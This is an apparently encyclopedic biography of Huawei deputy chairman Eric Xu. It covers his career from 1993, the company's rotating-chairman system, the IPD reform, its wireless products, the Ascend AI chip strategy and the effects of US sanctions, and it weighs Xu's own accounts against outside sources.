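# Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun): his career at Huawei and his part in its AI strategy

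## Who Eric Xu is and what a rotating chairman does

Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun, 徐直军) is a deputy chairman of Huawei, the Shenzhen company that makes telecoms equipment, smartphones and AI chips. He has worked there since 1993. He is also one of three "rotating chairmen", who take six-month turns leading the board. His latest turn runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 March 2027, according to 每日经济新闻's *徐直军10月1日起当值华为轮值董事长* (2026), a news brief on Huawei's announcement.

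Xu chaired the body that oversees all of Huawei's spending on products, has belonged to the company's small group of top leaders since 2011, and has become one of its main public voices on AI chips. Huawei is not listed on a stock market and chooses much of what it tells outsiders. Given his roles, Xu's statements are therefore often the best available evidence of its plans, though he is an interested party.

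### Hiring and posts

Xu holds a doctorate from Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Huawei's official biography, *Mr. Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu)*, lists the university but not his field of study.

Xu told the story of his hiring in an essay for *TIME* magazine, which he signed on 29 September 2026. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reprinted it with a translation in *华为轮值董事长罕见在美国《时代》杂志刊文* (2026). In May 1993, with his doctorate nearly done, Xu went to Shenzhen to look for work. At a friend's house he leafed through the *Shenzhen Special Zone Daily* and saw a full-page Huawei advertisement for people with master's degrees and doctorates. He found this odd, because Shenzhen was then a centre of processing and trade where few firms hired such people. He went for an interview the next day and got an offer. Other employers made offers too, but Huawei's personnel manager phoned him every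 week, and Huawei's salary was five times his doctoral supervisor's.

Xu started in August. He writes that more than 200 of the company's 600 employees were research and development engineers, and that five people with doctorates joined that year, when China awarded about 2,000 doctorates a year. These figures come from his own essay praising Huawei's early investment in talent, so he had reason to choose striking ones.

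The research team he joined was working on digital telephone switches, which connect calls. By Xu's account, Western switches cost about 3,000 yuan a line, while Huawei charged about 1,000 and still made a margin above 20%. Huawei also devised a remote module on an optical-fibre link, so that one central system could serve a whole county. Xu says "we" throughout this account and does not specify which part of the work was his. His own role becomes clear only in 2002, when Huawei put him in charge of Integrated Product Development (IPD), the system it had designed with IBM for choosing and developing products.

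Xu's official Huawei biography and the company's *2024 Annual Report* list his posts without dates. Xu gives the dates below from 1993 to 2011 in the essay, and those for 2018 come from press reports of that year's board election.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Research and development staff | From August 1993 |
| Head of the IPD reform | From 2002; gave up his IPD duties in 2011 |
| President of the wireless product line | From 2003; end not fixed |
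| Chair of the Investment Review Board (IRB), which oversees all product investments | From 2005; end not fixed |
| Chief Strategy & Marketing Officer | Not fixed |
| Chief Products & Solutions Officer | Not fixed |
| Rotating CEO | 2011 to 2018 |
| Chairman of the Strategy & Development Committee | Not fixed; took it up by September 2019 |
| Deputy chairman of the board | Start not fixed; in post by March 2018 |
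| Rotating chairman | Since 2018 |

### How the rotation works

Guo Ping, who shared the rotation with Xu for years, traced it to 2004 in an interview with Lev-Ram (2013), *Huawei’s Guo Ping on his company’s unusual governance structure*. That year the consulting firm Mercer helped Huawei set up an executive management team and proposed that the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, chair it. Ren refused and asked the other members to take turns, which eight of them did. Huawei later cut the eight to three, Guo, Xu and Ken Hu (Hu Houkun), who took six-month turns as "rotating CEO". Xu dates his own appointment to 2011, whereas Guo said the new system began in 2012. The dates may differ only because the three were named some time before their first turns got under way.

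The CEO on rotation was responsible for the company's financial results and took the lead in emergencies. He could decide some matters alone, while others needed a majority or went to the board, which met every month. The management team decided collectively on promotions of senior managers and changes to the salary structure, and executives stayed on that team after their six months as CEO ended. Ren kept the title of CEO throughout, so Huawei had both a permanent chief executive and a temporary one.

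That ended in March 2018. According to Caixin's *Huawei Rings Up Top-Level Management Changes* (2018), the company would now have a single CEO, Ren, as well as a chairman and a rotating chairman. Liang Hua replaced Sun Yafang, who had been chairman since 1999. Guo, Xu and Hu, previously rotating CEOs, became rotating chairmen, and Xu served first.

Huawei's board of directors manages the company and a separate supervisory board oversees it, so moving from chief executive to chairman is less of a step back from daily business than it would be at many companies. According to Huawei's annual report for 2024, the board has the power to approve the strategic plan and the yearly budget, to enter or leave an industry, and to appoint senior managers and set their pay. The board had 17 members and met 13 times that year. Its seven-member executive committee met 17 times. The committee examines major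 issues, decides those the board delegates to it, and follows up on the results.

The acting chairman leads both bodies. Huawei's leadership page, *Executives*, calls the acting chairman the company's "foremost leader" during the term. After six months, he or she returns to being one of three deputy chairmen but keeps the title of rotating chairman and the seat on the executive committee. Xu therefore still attends the meetings after his term ends, but no longer chairs them.

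Liang Hua, by contrast, is chairman all year round but has no seat on the executive committee. According to Huawei's *Annual Report 2020*, representatives of the employees who hold shares elect the chairman and the other directors. The directors then choose the deputy chairs, three of whom take turns as rotating chairman.

Ren has been CEO since 1988. He is an ordinary director without a seat on the executive committee. Current and retired employees hold most of the company's share capital through a union, and Ren's investment was nearly 0.65% at the end of 2024. But Yicai Global's *Huawei Switches to Rotating Chairman System With Ren Zhengfei Remaining CEO* reported that he also had a veto, which the title of rotating chairman does not confer.

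Xu is the only one of the original rotating CEOs still in the rotation. Guo left it and now chairs the supervisory board. In April 2026 David Wang (Wang Tao) replaced Hu as deputy chairman, which Caixin's *Huawei Names Wang Tao Vice Chairman in Leadership Reshuffle* (2026) described as part of a gradual shift between generations. The third member is Sabrina Meng (Meng Wanzhou), the chief financial officer and Ren's daughter. 凤凰网's *华为管理层更新* (2026), which reproduces the board list of October 2026, lists Xu, Meng and Wang as the three deputy chairs.

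### Why Huawei rotates, and who holds power

Huawei says it rotates the chairmanship so that its fate does not depend on any one person. In its 2024 report, it presents collective leadership, with checks on each body's authority, as the way to an orderly succession. Guo compared the system to migrating birds, which he told Lev-Ram cross the Atlantic in a V and take turns at the front. He credited the idea to *Flight of the Buffalo*, an American management book. When she asked whether the system was permanent or a plan for the succession, he said Huawei needed more time to see how it worked.

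By May 2020, Ren was calling the rotation system relatively successful. In an interview quoted in Pandaily's *Huawei’s Rotating Chairman Changes From Xu Zhijun to Guo Ping*, he said that it kept the company fresh and its management stable. He also said that between turns, a rotating chairman travels, advises departments with the authority of a senior leader, and works out what he will reform in his next turn. If that is right, Xu's influence should not drop much when his six months end.

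Outside observers have had trouble telling who holds authority at Huawei. Li's *Huawei makes first management shuffle in six years* reported that the 2018 change puzzled some analysts, and that Bryan Ma of the research firm IDC found it unclear how the new arrangement would help. Nine months later, TechCentral's *Will Huawei's real leader please stand up* (2018), a news agency commentary, still called it a confusing game of musical chairs. The journalist Eva Dou, who wrote a book on Huawei, thinks some of the vagueness is deliberate. In ChinaTalk's interview *The House of Huawei*, she compared the company's collective leadership to the way China's government works, with a senior group that includes semi-retired figures and no clear division of responsibilities. She thinks Ren is still "the top guy" and that the real test will come when he hands over control.

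Dou's judgment deserves more weight than the first reactions of 2018 because it rests on years of archival work, including the memoirs of officials who had dealt with Huawei. It also fits the formal rules, since a company can spread decisions over a committee of seven while its founder keeps the last word on the few he cares about most. Xu's title therefore proves that he belongs to the group that decides, but showing that he got his way on a particular decision requires evidence about that decision.

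### Xu's acting terms

Huawei announces the turns in short notices. Xu's first turn ended when Guo took over on 1 October 2018, according to Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chairman Tenure* (2018). The 2019 notice of the same title covers his second turn, and later notices with that title cover his 2022 and 2024 turns. Pandaily gives the dates for 2021. Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure* covers his 2025 turn.

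| Xu's acting term | Months since his previous one |
|---|---|
| Spring 2018 to 30 September 2018 | First turn |
| 1 October 2019 to 31 March 2020 | 12 |
| 1 April 2021 to 30 September 2021 | 12 |
| 1 October 2022 to 31 March 2023 | 12 |
| 1 April 2024 to 30 September 2024 | 12 |
| 1 April 2025 to 30 September 2025 | 6 |
| 1 October 2026 to 31 March 2027 | 12 |

With three people in the rotation, each should wait a year between turns, but in 2025 Xu waited six months. Meng had followed him in October 2024, according to Huawei's notice of her turn. Hu was next in the order and was still a rotating chairman at the end of 2025, but Huawei gave the turn to Xu. Its notices normally cite only the rotation system, but this one added "business strategy arrangements", which the company did not explain. The notice does not indicate whether these were connected with AI chips, which Xu discussed at length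 later in 2025, or with Hu's departure from the rotation a year afterwards.

The title "rotating chairman" can easily mislead, because more than one person holds it at a time. Huawei held Huawei Connect, its yearly conference in Shanghai, from 17 to 19 September 2026. Wang, then acting chairman, gave the keynote speech on the first day. A company text in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) introduces him as deputy chairman and rotating chairman. During the conference, Xu answered questions from the press about Huawei's new computing architecture. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) also called Xu rotating chairman in *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (2026), and both descriptions were correct.

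Publication dates can also mislead readers about Xu's role when he made a statement. Yicai published its summary on 6 October, after Xu had succeeded Wang, as Telecompaper's *Xu appointed as Huawei's rotating chairman* confirms. A reader who checked only that date would conclude that Xu gave those answers as acting head of the board, but he gave them as a deputy chairman between turns. Similarly, Xu signed the *TIME* essay two days before his term began, and 观察者网 reprinted it six weeks into the term. To know in what capacity Xu said something, one has to compare the day he said it with the table above.

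Huawei let Xu take the questions while someone else was acting chairman, which suggests that he speaks for the company on computing whether or not he holds that post. One conference is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what Ren said about the work chairmen do between turns.

### Processors, training and process nodes

Much of what Xu says in public is about AI processors, chips that do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the computation an AI model needs. Huawei's line is called Ascend. Training a model means feeding it data and adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its output improves. Training a large model takes thousands of processors, which must keep exchanging their results. Running a finished model, or "inference", uses those numbers, unchanged, to answer a request. One answer takes far less computing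 than training, but a popular service has to produce answers all day. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Newer nodes put more and faster transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, on each chip and usually need less power for the same work, so a company that cannot get chips made on the newest nodes has to make up the lost performance in other ways.

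## Wireless networks and the reform of product development

When Xu joined Huawei's switch team in 1993, demand for phones in China far exceeded supply, and many townships and villages were scattered around the cities. A full switch in each one cost too much for the few lines it would serve, while long copper wires back to the city were expensive and weakened the signal. Huawei's remote module solved both problems by connecting village phones to a small unit nearby, which was linked by fibre to the county's shared central switch.

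At the price and margin Xu gives, Huawei kept more than 200 yuan a line, so a county with 10,000 lines would have given it over 2 million yuan to spend on engineers and the next product. Xu writes in the *TIME* essay reprinted by 观察者网 that by 2002 Huawei had 22,000 employees and revenue of nearly $4 billion. More than 10,000 of them were research and development engineers, so engineers' share of the workforce had risen from about a third to almost half.

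Outside histories support the outline of this story, though not the prices. *Open Innovation at Huawei* (Jaisingh, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes how Huawei began by selling other firms' switches and then did its own research, while other Chinese companies formed joint ventures to get foreign know-how. A Belgian manufacturer and a Chinese state-owned factory set up one such venture, Shanghai Bell, according to ChinaFile's *Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics*. *Huawei's R&D Management Transformation* (Wu, Murmann and colleagues, 2020) dates Huawei's independent development to its fourth year of operation, so Xu joined work already under way. Without a foreign partner, Huawei did not have to share the profits from its switches, but it had no one to share the losses with.

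### How far to trust the *TIME* essay

Xu's essay is the main source for his part in what followed. IT之家's *华为徐直军回忆分布式基站诞生* (2026) gives the essay's English title as *Inside Huawei's innovation journey* and reports that Huawei shared the essay on X on 11 November 2026. Two days earlier, Huawei's press release *Huawei Chronicles 30 Years of Wireless Innovation* (WebWire, 2026) had announced a four-part documentary about the company's wireless inventions, including the two that Xu describes at most length.

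The timing suggests a publicity campaign, but neither 观察者网 nor IT之家 reports whether *TIME*'s editors commissioned the essay or Huawei paid for the space. Either way, Xu signed it with his Huawei titles, and it is a senior executive's account of his company's history. It is most useful on who did what inside Huawei, which few outsiders could know, and least reliable on how far Huawei led its rivals.

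### Integrated Product Development

Ren visited several American technology companies in 1997, liked the way they developed products and hired IBM to help Huawei do the same. The reform began in 1999. Xu was one of many participants until he took charge in 2002, to his own surprise. He then worked with IBM's consultants to extend the new process to all of Huawei's research and development.

Xu writes that before the reform, success depended on a few outstanding people, and whether a product turned out well was largely a matter of chance. A scholarly account, *Transforming Product Development at Huawei* (2020), describes product failures, lengthening development times and rising research costs. These problems are related, because a company that discovers late that nobody wants a product has already paid most of its development cost.

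IPD is meant to prevent this by treating each new product as an investment, which managers approve in instalments. A product development team does the work, and a separate team of senior managers controls the money. *Understanding Integrated Product Development (IPD)*, by the software firm ZenTao, lists people from research, marketing, finance, quality, production, procurement and after-sales service among the development team's members. PMI's *Where the rubber meets the product development road* shows that IBM used the same two teams in its own business.

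The development team holds technical reviews to check whether the design works. The managers hold separate decision reviews to judge whether the product is still worth paying for, so a product can pass all its technical reviews and still lose its funding.

Huawei's version has six phases, usually called concept, plan, development, qualification, launch and life cycle. As an example, suppose engineers propose a smaller remote module for villages with very few phones. The figures in this example are invented, except for a profit of 200 yuan a line, which is close to Xu's figure.

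In the concept phase, a small team estimates what the module would cost to develop and how many lines operators would buy. If development costs 20 million yuan and Huawei earns 200 yuan per line, it must sell 100,000 lines to break even. Managers would probably end the project there, having spent little, if the team forecast sales of 60,000 lines, but at 300,000 they would probably fund the planning phase, in which the team settles the design, schedule, suppliers and full budget. The decision review at the end of planning matters most, because approval releases most of the money and staff.

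Engineers then develop the module. During qualification, the team tests it and checks that the factory can make it in quantity. If one part costs more than expected and the profit falls to 100 yuan a line, the break-even point rises to 200,000 lines, and the team must report that figure to the managers before launch. The managers may go ahead, ask for a cheaper design or cancel. If they go ahead, the team tracks sales and repairs through the life-cycle phase until the managers decide to withdraw the product.

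The method depends on the forecasts. Marketing staff can ask county operators how many lines they need, but have much less evidence for a forecast when nobody has bought anything like the product before. The reviews also take a lot of staff time. ZenTao is favourable to IPD but warns that it "is not a lightweight process" and was built for large organisations.

Xu puts the consulting fees Huawei paid IBM from 1997 to 2006 at nearly $600 million, and thinks this may be the largest such contract in China's history. That averages about $60 million a year, or roughly 1.5% of Huawei's revenue in 2002. Learning IPD probably cost less than the total, because Huawei also used IBM and other consultants to reform its supply chain and finances.

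Xu's evidence that IPD worked is that Huawei now uses it to manage 110,000 research and development staff, against 10,000 when the system was new. Huawei could hardly have coordinated so many people by relying on a few gifted engineers, but its growth also had other causes, such as the worldwide spread of mobile phones. The fullest academic history is *The Management Transformation of Huawei* (2020), by Wu, Murmann and colleagues. Its charts of product failures and development times start in 2001 and 2003, after the reform had begun, so they cannot by themselves show how much IPD improved on the old way of working. Former Huawei managers were also among the book's most important informants, and a group of former executives supported the institute behind it. The book is more systematic than Xu's account, but some of its sources shared his experience and may share his view of it.

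### What the Investment Review Board decides

A management team can compare projects within its own field, but the IRB decides how much Huawei should spend on each field, such as wireless equipment or switches. *What Is Huawei's IRB and How It Signals a New AI Push*, a post on the trade blog Software Engineering 3.0 Era, lists the IRB's duties as overseeing product investments, allocating resources, managing risk and coordinating between businesses. The post overstates the IRB's power by calling it Huawei's highest authority on such matters, since the board of directors approves the budget.

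Chairing the IRB gave Xu influence over products he had no part in designing. He had become president of the wireless product line in 2003. If he still held that job when he became IRB chair in 2005, he may have had a conflict of interest, because he was helping to judge his own division's requests for money against those of other divisions.

Although Xu gave up his IPD duties in 2011, he writes that he still spends much of his time keeping the system up to date. By October 2026 Richard Yu (Yu Chengdong), who had worked under him in wireless, was chairing the IRB, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Highlights Continuous Innovation, Securing Competitive Edge Through Technological Breakthroughs* (2026).

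### The wireless business goes abroad

The wireless division had just over 2,000 people when Xu took it over, and was working on equipment for third-generation (3G) mobile networks. Huawei had until then supplied fixed networks, and his task was to expand its business to mobile ones. But Chinese operators needed licences to build 3G networks, and the government repeatedly postponed issuing them until January 2009. Huawei was paying to develop products it could not yet sell at home. Xu writes that the delay forced the company to look for customers overseas.

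European operators already had 3G licences, but they also had established suppliers and little reason to trust a newcomer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Competing Through Joint Innovation* describes how Huawei first sent senior managers to offer them rebates of 35% to 95% in return for a long-term relationship. Leading European customers saw the practice as illegitimate and as a sign of poor, imitative technology. Huawei then hired local account managers and, on their advice, dropped the discounts.

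Xu's essay attributes the European breakthrough to better engineering and doesn't mention that Huawei first tried to compete in Europe on price. The two accounts are compatible, because Huawei also worked closely with European operators on their technical problems. The *MIT Sloan Management Review* article treats that cooperation as the main reason for Huawei's success.

### The distributed base station

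Yu was in charge of Huawei's products for WCDMA, one of the main 3G technologies. While inspecting equipment rooms with the Dutch operator Telfort, he saw that European sites were extremely expensive and that Telfort had no space for new base stations. A base station connects nearby phones to the network. Its digital part processes calls and data, and its radio part converts them to and from radio signals. The usual design put both parts in a large cabinet on the ground or in an equipment room, with a thick cable running up to the antenna.

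Yu phoned Xu from Europe and suggested splitting the station in two. The radio unit would go on the mast, close to the antenna, and optical fibre would connect it to the digital unit. The digital unit would be a box small enough to fit inside a cabinet Telfort already had, so Telfort would need no new room for its 3G equipment. The design also saves electricity, because a radio signal loses much of its strength in a long metal cable and this design uses very little of that cable.

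Huawei had used a similar arrangement in its county telephone systems, where fibre connected a central machine to smaller units near the customers. Xu does not make the comparison, and it is unclear whether Yu had it in mind, though he too had worked on Huawei's early switches.

Telfort chose Huawei for its 3G network in December 2004, according to a Huawei news release cited by *MIT Sloan Management Review*, and the first distributed base stations went into service there in 2005. Huawei claims on its website, which IT之家 quotes, that Telfort's running costs then fell by more than Huawei had estimated during their talks. IT之家 also reports that the design cut a site's power use by more than 57% and installation time by a third, but does not say which older equipment it was compared with. These gains are plausible, but Huawei had an incentive to publish its best results.

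Xu writes that many operators and equipment makers resisted the idea before it became the standard form of 3G, 4G and 5G base stations. He is right that the design spread throughout the industry, but not all of Huawei's competitors opposed it. In 2003 Ericsson, NEC, Nortel and Siemens joined Huawei in drawing up the Common Public Radio Interface, a shared specification for the link between a base station's digital and radio parts. Huawei may well have been quicker than others to turn the split into a product that suited crowded European sites, but that is a smaller achievement than being the only company to have the idea.

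### SingleRAN

Operators that added 3G could not switch off 2G, because many customers still had older phones. They ran two sets of equipment, often at the same site, and paid for the space, power and maintenance of both. Each new generation could add another set.

In a discussion with Telefónica Germany, Yu proposed putting 2G and 3G into one base station. Huawei later worked with the operator Vodafone to launch the design as SingleRAN (single radio access network). The network generations share a cabinet and much of its hardware, so an operator can add a new generation by changing circuit boards or software while keeping the rest of the site. Xu writes that SingleRAN now covers 2G to 5G and that it too became the standard in practice around the world.

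Xu credits Yu with the original idea in both cases. His part in the distributed base station was to agree that it would work and, as head of the division, to decide with Yu to develop it. He describes no personal role in SingleRAN beyond leading the business that produced it. This account is believable, since Xu gains little by crediting Yu, although it also flatters a colleague who is now one of Huawei's most prominent executives.

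Xu writes that he values IPD because it made Huawei less dependent on exceptional individuals, yet the two products that he thinks made Huawei a leader in mobile networks began with the observations of one man, Yu. Most likely, IPD helped Huawei test, fund and manufacture Yu's ideas but did not produce them.

### Strategy, marketing and products

Xu also served as Chief Strategy & Marketing Officer and as Chief Products & Solutions Officer. Huawei's biography lists both jobs between the wireless presidency and the IRB chair. If the list is chronological, he would have held both between 2003 and 2005, which would have left little time for either. The list may instead group similar posts. Xu mentions neither job in the essay.

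His titles suggest that he was responsible first for choosing markets and presenting Huawei to customers, and then for the products. In IPD, marketing forecasts demand and the product organisation supplies most of the engineers, so Xu would have run both sides of the process, as well as the board that judged the results. It is unclear how many people reported to him in either post or how much money he controlled.

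### 2012 Laboratories

A system that requires a sales forecast for every project is poorly suited to research that may not lead to a product for ten years. In 2011 Huawei merged its research teams into a new organisation, 2012 Laboratories, to work on basic research, core technologies and engineering methods. The name comes from the disaster film *2012*, in which people survive a global flood in giant arks. Xu writes that Huawei was looking for its own "Noah's Ark" in a coming flood of digital information. The laboratories were operating by July 2012, when Ren held a discussion with their experts. Telecom Lead's *Huawei chairman Ren Zhengfei talks about telecom innovation, Cisco, Microsoft, Apple, etc* reported the discussion.

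Part of the research money comes from the company as a whole and the rest from the business units. Company money can support work that no unit yet wants, while a unit that pays for research can press for results it can use. Xu does not give the proportions, which matter because a laboratory funded mainly by the units would tend to work on their next products.

Xu writes that Huawei has spent more than 10% of its revenue on research and development every year, and a total of 1.8 trillion yuan (over $270 billion) from 2007 to 2025. Huawei said in a press release distributed by Media OutReach Newswire that the share has recently risen above 20%. MIT Sloan Management Review found from the companies' annual reports that Huawei had outspent Ericsson, Nokia and Alcatel-Lucent on research and development since 2010, and had spent a larger share of its revenue on it than Ericsson since 2015.

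Xu writes that he has shaped the laboratories' organisation, staff and research programme from the first day, and claims that they incubated 5G, automated driving and the Ascend chips. The claim is strongest for automated driving, which is also the essay's clearest example of a research programme that Xu started himself. In 2012 he led the creation of a connected-car laboratory within 2012 Laboratories to study future vehicle technology, and he traces Huawei's automated-driving system to it.

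By Xu's own dates, Huawei began 5G research in 2009, two years before 2012 Laboratories existed, so the laboratories can only have taken over and expanded work that others had started. Xu writes that the laboratories began to study AI in 2016, only two years before Huawei presented the Ascend chips in public. That is a short time to develop a new processor, so Huawei must have drawn on chip-design skills it already had. Xu does not describe what he personally decided about Ascend at this stage.

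## Rotating CEO and chairman: the AI strategy and US sanctions, 2011 to 2024

As a rotating CEO, Xu spoke for the whole company when he said in April 2013 that Huawei was "not interested in the U.S. market anymore", according to Light Reading's *Huawei Gives Up on US Telecom*. He was answering a question at Huawei's yearly meeting for analysts about a congressional report that had called Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, security risks. The House Intelligence Committee had warned buyers against both companies because of their links to the Chinese state, as Mobile World Live explained. A month before Xu spoke, the American operator Sprint and its prospective buyer SoftBank had assured the committee that they would not buy Huawei equipment.

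Some reporters took Xu's answer to mean that Huawei was leaving the US market. Zhang and Yu (2013) reported in *Telecom giant makes clear it's not exiting US market* that the company denied this. Inquirer's *China's Huawei says US not 'key' market* reported that, according to Huawei, he had meant only its business with telecoms operators. That is believable, since operators were the customers the committee's warning had driven away.

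Xu later also chaired the Strategy & Development Committee. He held the post by September 2019, but it is unclear whether he already held it when Huawei drew up its AI strategy. A Huawei annual report lists the committee as one of four that assist the board, alongside those for human resources, finance and audit. The board decides corporate strategy, so the committee probably influences it through the proposals it prepares. A strategy committee would be expected to consider which industries and technologies Huawei should be in, whereas the IRB chooses which products to fund.

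### Project Da Vinci

In 2018 the American news site The Information reported that Huawei had an internal programme called Project Da Vinci to put AI into everything from smartphones to data centres, according to TechRadar's *Huawei is preparing a major AI hardware push*. Xu led the programme, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Gizchina's *Huawei’s ‘Da Vinci Project’ Unmasked*. Executives reportedly met every month to discuss how to add AI to each product. The programme included a data-centre chip meant to end Huawei's dependence on Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI processors.

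Xu responded in October 2018 by confirming a Da Vinci "project" but denying that there was a Da Vinci "plan", according to *Huawei released two AI chips* (2018), an anonymous English repost of a report by the Chinese news portal NetEase. He said that he paid attention to every project, including this one, and that the other details in the press were untrue.

The press was nevertheless right about the main point. On the day he said this, Xu presented a data-centre chip, and Huawei calls the design behind all its AI chips the Da Vinci architecture. It is less certain that Xu led the project. That claim comes from unnamed people, and his general denial would cover it, though the translation of his denial is too rough to rely on heavily.

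### The strategy of October 2018

Xu announced Huawei's AI strategy at Huawei Connect on 10 October 2018, ten days after his first acting term ended. Guo was leading the board by then, although the trade publication DCD called Xu the "rotating CEO of the moment". Huawei also had Xu speak about computing during someone else's term in 2026.

According to the machine transcript *Huawei Connect 2018 Day 1 Keynote Live* (2018), Xu argued that AI research was far ahead of its use. Only 4% of enterprises had invested in AI or deployed it. Training a complex model often took days or months, and computing power was costly and scarce. He wanted training to take minutes or even seconds.

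The strategy had five parts: basic research, a complete range of AI products, cooperation with outside developers and universities, AI in Huawei's existing products, and AI in its own routine work. Xu spent most of his time on the product range, which Huawei called "full-stack" and "all-scenario". Huawei (2018) defined the stack as four layers:

- **Chips:** the Ascend processors.
- **Chip enablement:** CANN, a library of basic operations and tools for writing new ones, which lets software use the chips efficiently.
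- **Framework:** MindSpore, in which developers describe, train and run a model.
- **Application enablement:** ModelArts and other services that help companies build AI into their products.

"All-scenario" meant that the same chip architecture would serve public and private clouds, industrial equipment and consumer devices. Dang Wenshuan, Huawei's chief strategy architect, said a cloud processor might need to perform 200 trillion operations a second and an earphone only 20 million, a ten-millionfold difference. Huawei therefore planned five sizes of Ascend, called Max, Mini, Lite, Tiny and Nano. With a common architecture, developers could move an application from one size to another with less rewriting. When reporters asked Xu why Huawei didn't use designs from Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip company, he said they were very good but could not cover the whole range.

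Xu presented the first two chips with these specifications:

| | Ascend 910 (Max) | Ascend 310 (Mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training in data centres | Running models in equipment such as cameras |
| Process node | 7 nanometres | 12 nanometres |
| Claimed peak speed | 256 trillion calculations a second, on 16-bit numbers | 16 trillion operations a second, on integers |
| Maximum power | 350 watts | 8 watts |
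| Availability | Second quarter of 2019 | Already on sale |

Xu said the Ascend 910 was twice as powerful as its nearest competitor, Nvidia's V100, according to Jiang (2018), in *Huawei unveils new AI chips for servers*. He was comparing peak speeds, and customers could not yet buy the 910. He also promised a cluster of 1,024 Ascend 910s with a total speed of 256 petaflops, or 256 thousand trillion calculations a second. That is roughly the sum of the chips' peak speeds. Real clusters do less useful work because processors lose time waiting for one another's results.

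### Selling hardware but not chips

Huawei would not sell the chips on their own, but would use them in the accelerator cards, servers and cloud services it sold. Xu therefore argued that Huawei competed with hardware and cloud providers, and DCD quoted him as saying there was "no competition between Huawei and chip makers". He also said the media had invented the claim that Huawei would supply the chips to Microsoft.

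His distinction describes what Huawei offered for sale, but a company that buys an Ascend server has less need of one with Nvidia chips. Huawei's servers had until then mainly used Intel and Nvidia processors, Jiang reported, so every Ascend chip inside them could also mean one fewer sale for those suppliers. The plan gave Huawei a way to stand out in the Chinese cloud market, which Alibaba dominated and which Huawei's cloud unit had entered only the year before.

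In a 2025 interview, Xu said Huawei's leaders had agreed that the company would make its money from Ascend hardware, and that it was neither a model company nor an application company (Sun, 2025, *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*). This helps explain why Huawei would pay to develop MindSpore and then give it away, since free software can attract developers who then need hardware to run it.

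Xu also said that many experts had opposed MindSpore. The safer course was to make Ascend work with CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers already used, but he feared that Huawei would invest heavily in compatibility and then lose access to CUDA. Using its own software made Huawei independent of CUDA but made its chips harder to adopt. By Xu's own account, Huawei's tools still lagged behind Nvidia's in 2025, and many engineers did not want to switch.

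### The launches of 2019

Xu launched the Ascend 910 and MindSpore in Shenzhen on 23 August 2019. Huawei (2019) reported that the chip reached its planned speed while using at most 310 watts, 40 fewer than planned. It also reported that the chip and MindSpore together trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model, about twice as fast as other mainstream processors running TensorFlow, Google's framework. Huawei did not identify those processors. Xu said everything was going according to plan, although he had promised the 910 for the second quarter and launched it in the third. He also promised to make MindSpore open source in early 2020.

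Hu presented the first large cluster, the Atlas 900, at Huawei Connect on 18 September. It contained about 1,000 Ascend 910s and trained ResNet-50 in 59.8 seconds, according to *Huawei Launches ‘World’s Fastest AI Training Cluster’* (Zhao, 2019). Huawei had met Xu's goal of training in seconds, at least for a model that was small even then. Training language models with hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes far more computation.

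### What the US measures stopped

Huawei was already under American sanctions by the time of these launches. On 16 May 2019 the US Department of Commerce put Huawei and 70 affiliates on its Entity List, which meant they needed government approval to buy components from American companies, as Fierce Network's *Huawei CEO says further U.S. restrictions could open ‘Pandora’s Box’* explained. The department said Huawei's activities were contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, citing criminal charges that Huawei had broken American sanctions on Iran. Huawei denied the charges.

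Google stopped providing some Android services for Huawei's phones, and Huawei cancelled a laptop because it could not be sure of getting the parts, according to Barrett (2019), in *Huawei Launches New A.I. Chip As Company Enters ‘Battle Mode’ To Survive*. The department eased the restrictions by allowing some trade to continue for 90 days at a time. At the Ascend launch, Xu said that Huawei had become used to the restrictions and did not expect relief. The American chip-design software companies Synopsys and Cadence could no longer work with Huawei, but he said there would always be alternatives. Ren sounded more worried that week, telling staff that the company faced a "live or die moment".

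Huawei's most important chip supplier was the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which made the chips designed by HiSilicon, Huawei's semiconductor company. TSMC could keep making them after Huawei was put on the Entity List, because the listing mainly controlled American goods and technology.

The Department of Commerce closed this gap in two steps. In May 2020 it required foreign factories to get a licence before using American equipment or software to make chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC depended on such equipment and software. That August the department extended the requirement to chips designed by other companies, because Huawei could otherwise have bought ready-made ones. It said Huawei had been using foreign production to get around the Entity List, which had restricted its purchases from American companies since 2019.

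Guo, who had become acting chairman in April, gave Huawei's public response to the May rule. He told analysts that "survival" was now the main objective (Barrett, 2020, *Huawei says “survival” is primary focus as U.S. expands restrictions*). The research firm TechInsights later linked the loss of access to advanced chip factories to a sharp fall in Huawei's revenue in 2021.

The rules also hurt the AI business. Xu told Sun that Huawei had so few Ascend 910s in stock that it "didn't dare" sell them to internet companies and kept them for key national industries and public services. Internet companies were among the most likely buyers of large training systems, so Huawei lost sales and demanding users who could have helped it improve its software.

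### What Xu said about the sanctions

Xu presented Huawei's 2019 results on 31 March 2020, six weeks before the first of the new chip rules. He took questions from more than 80 media outlets, according to Huawei's transcript (2020). TechNode (2020) reported that revenue had risen 19.1% to 858.8 billion yuan, but profit had grown only 5.6%, compared with 25.1% the year before. Xu attributed the slowdown to extra research spending "to fix the holes", meaning parts and software that Huawei had to replace, according to Capacity Media's *Huawei chairman warns of ‘slaughter on the chopping board’ by US ban* (2020).

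*Huawei blames U.S. ban for $12 billion in lost revenue last year* (Barrett, 2020) reported Huawei's estimate that it lost $12 billion in revenue to the ban, equal to about a tenth of its 2019 revenue. Outsiders cannot check the estimate against the accounts because it covers sales that never took place.

Xu already knew that Washington might stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. He warned that this would do lasting damage to the global supply chain, according to TechCentral's *Huawei warns US against opening ‘Pandora’s box’* (2020). He also said that Beijing would not "stand by and watch Huawei be slaughtered on the chopping board", and asked why China should not ban American 5G chips and products that contained them. This was an unusually open threat for a company that had long tried to persuade foreign governments that it was independent of the Chinese state, and it did not prevent the rules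 that followed.

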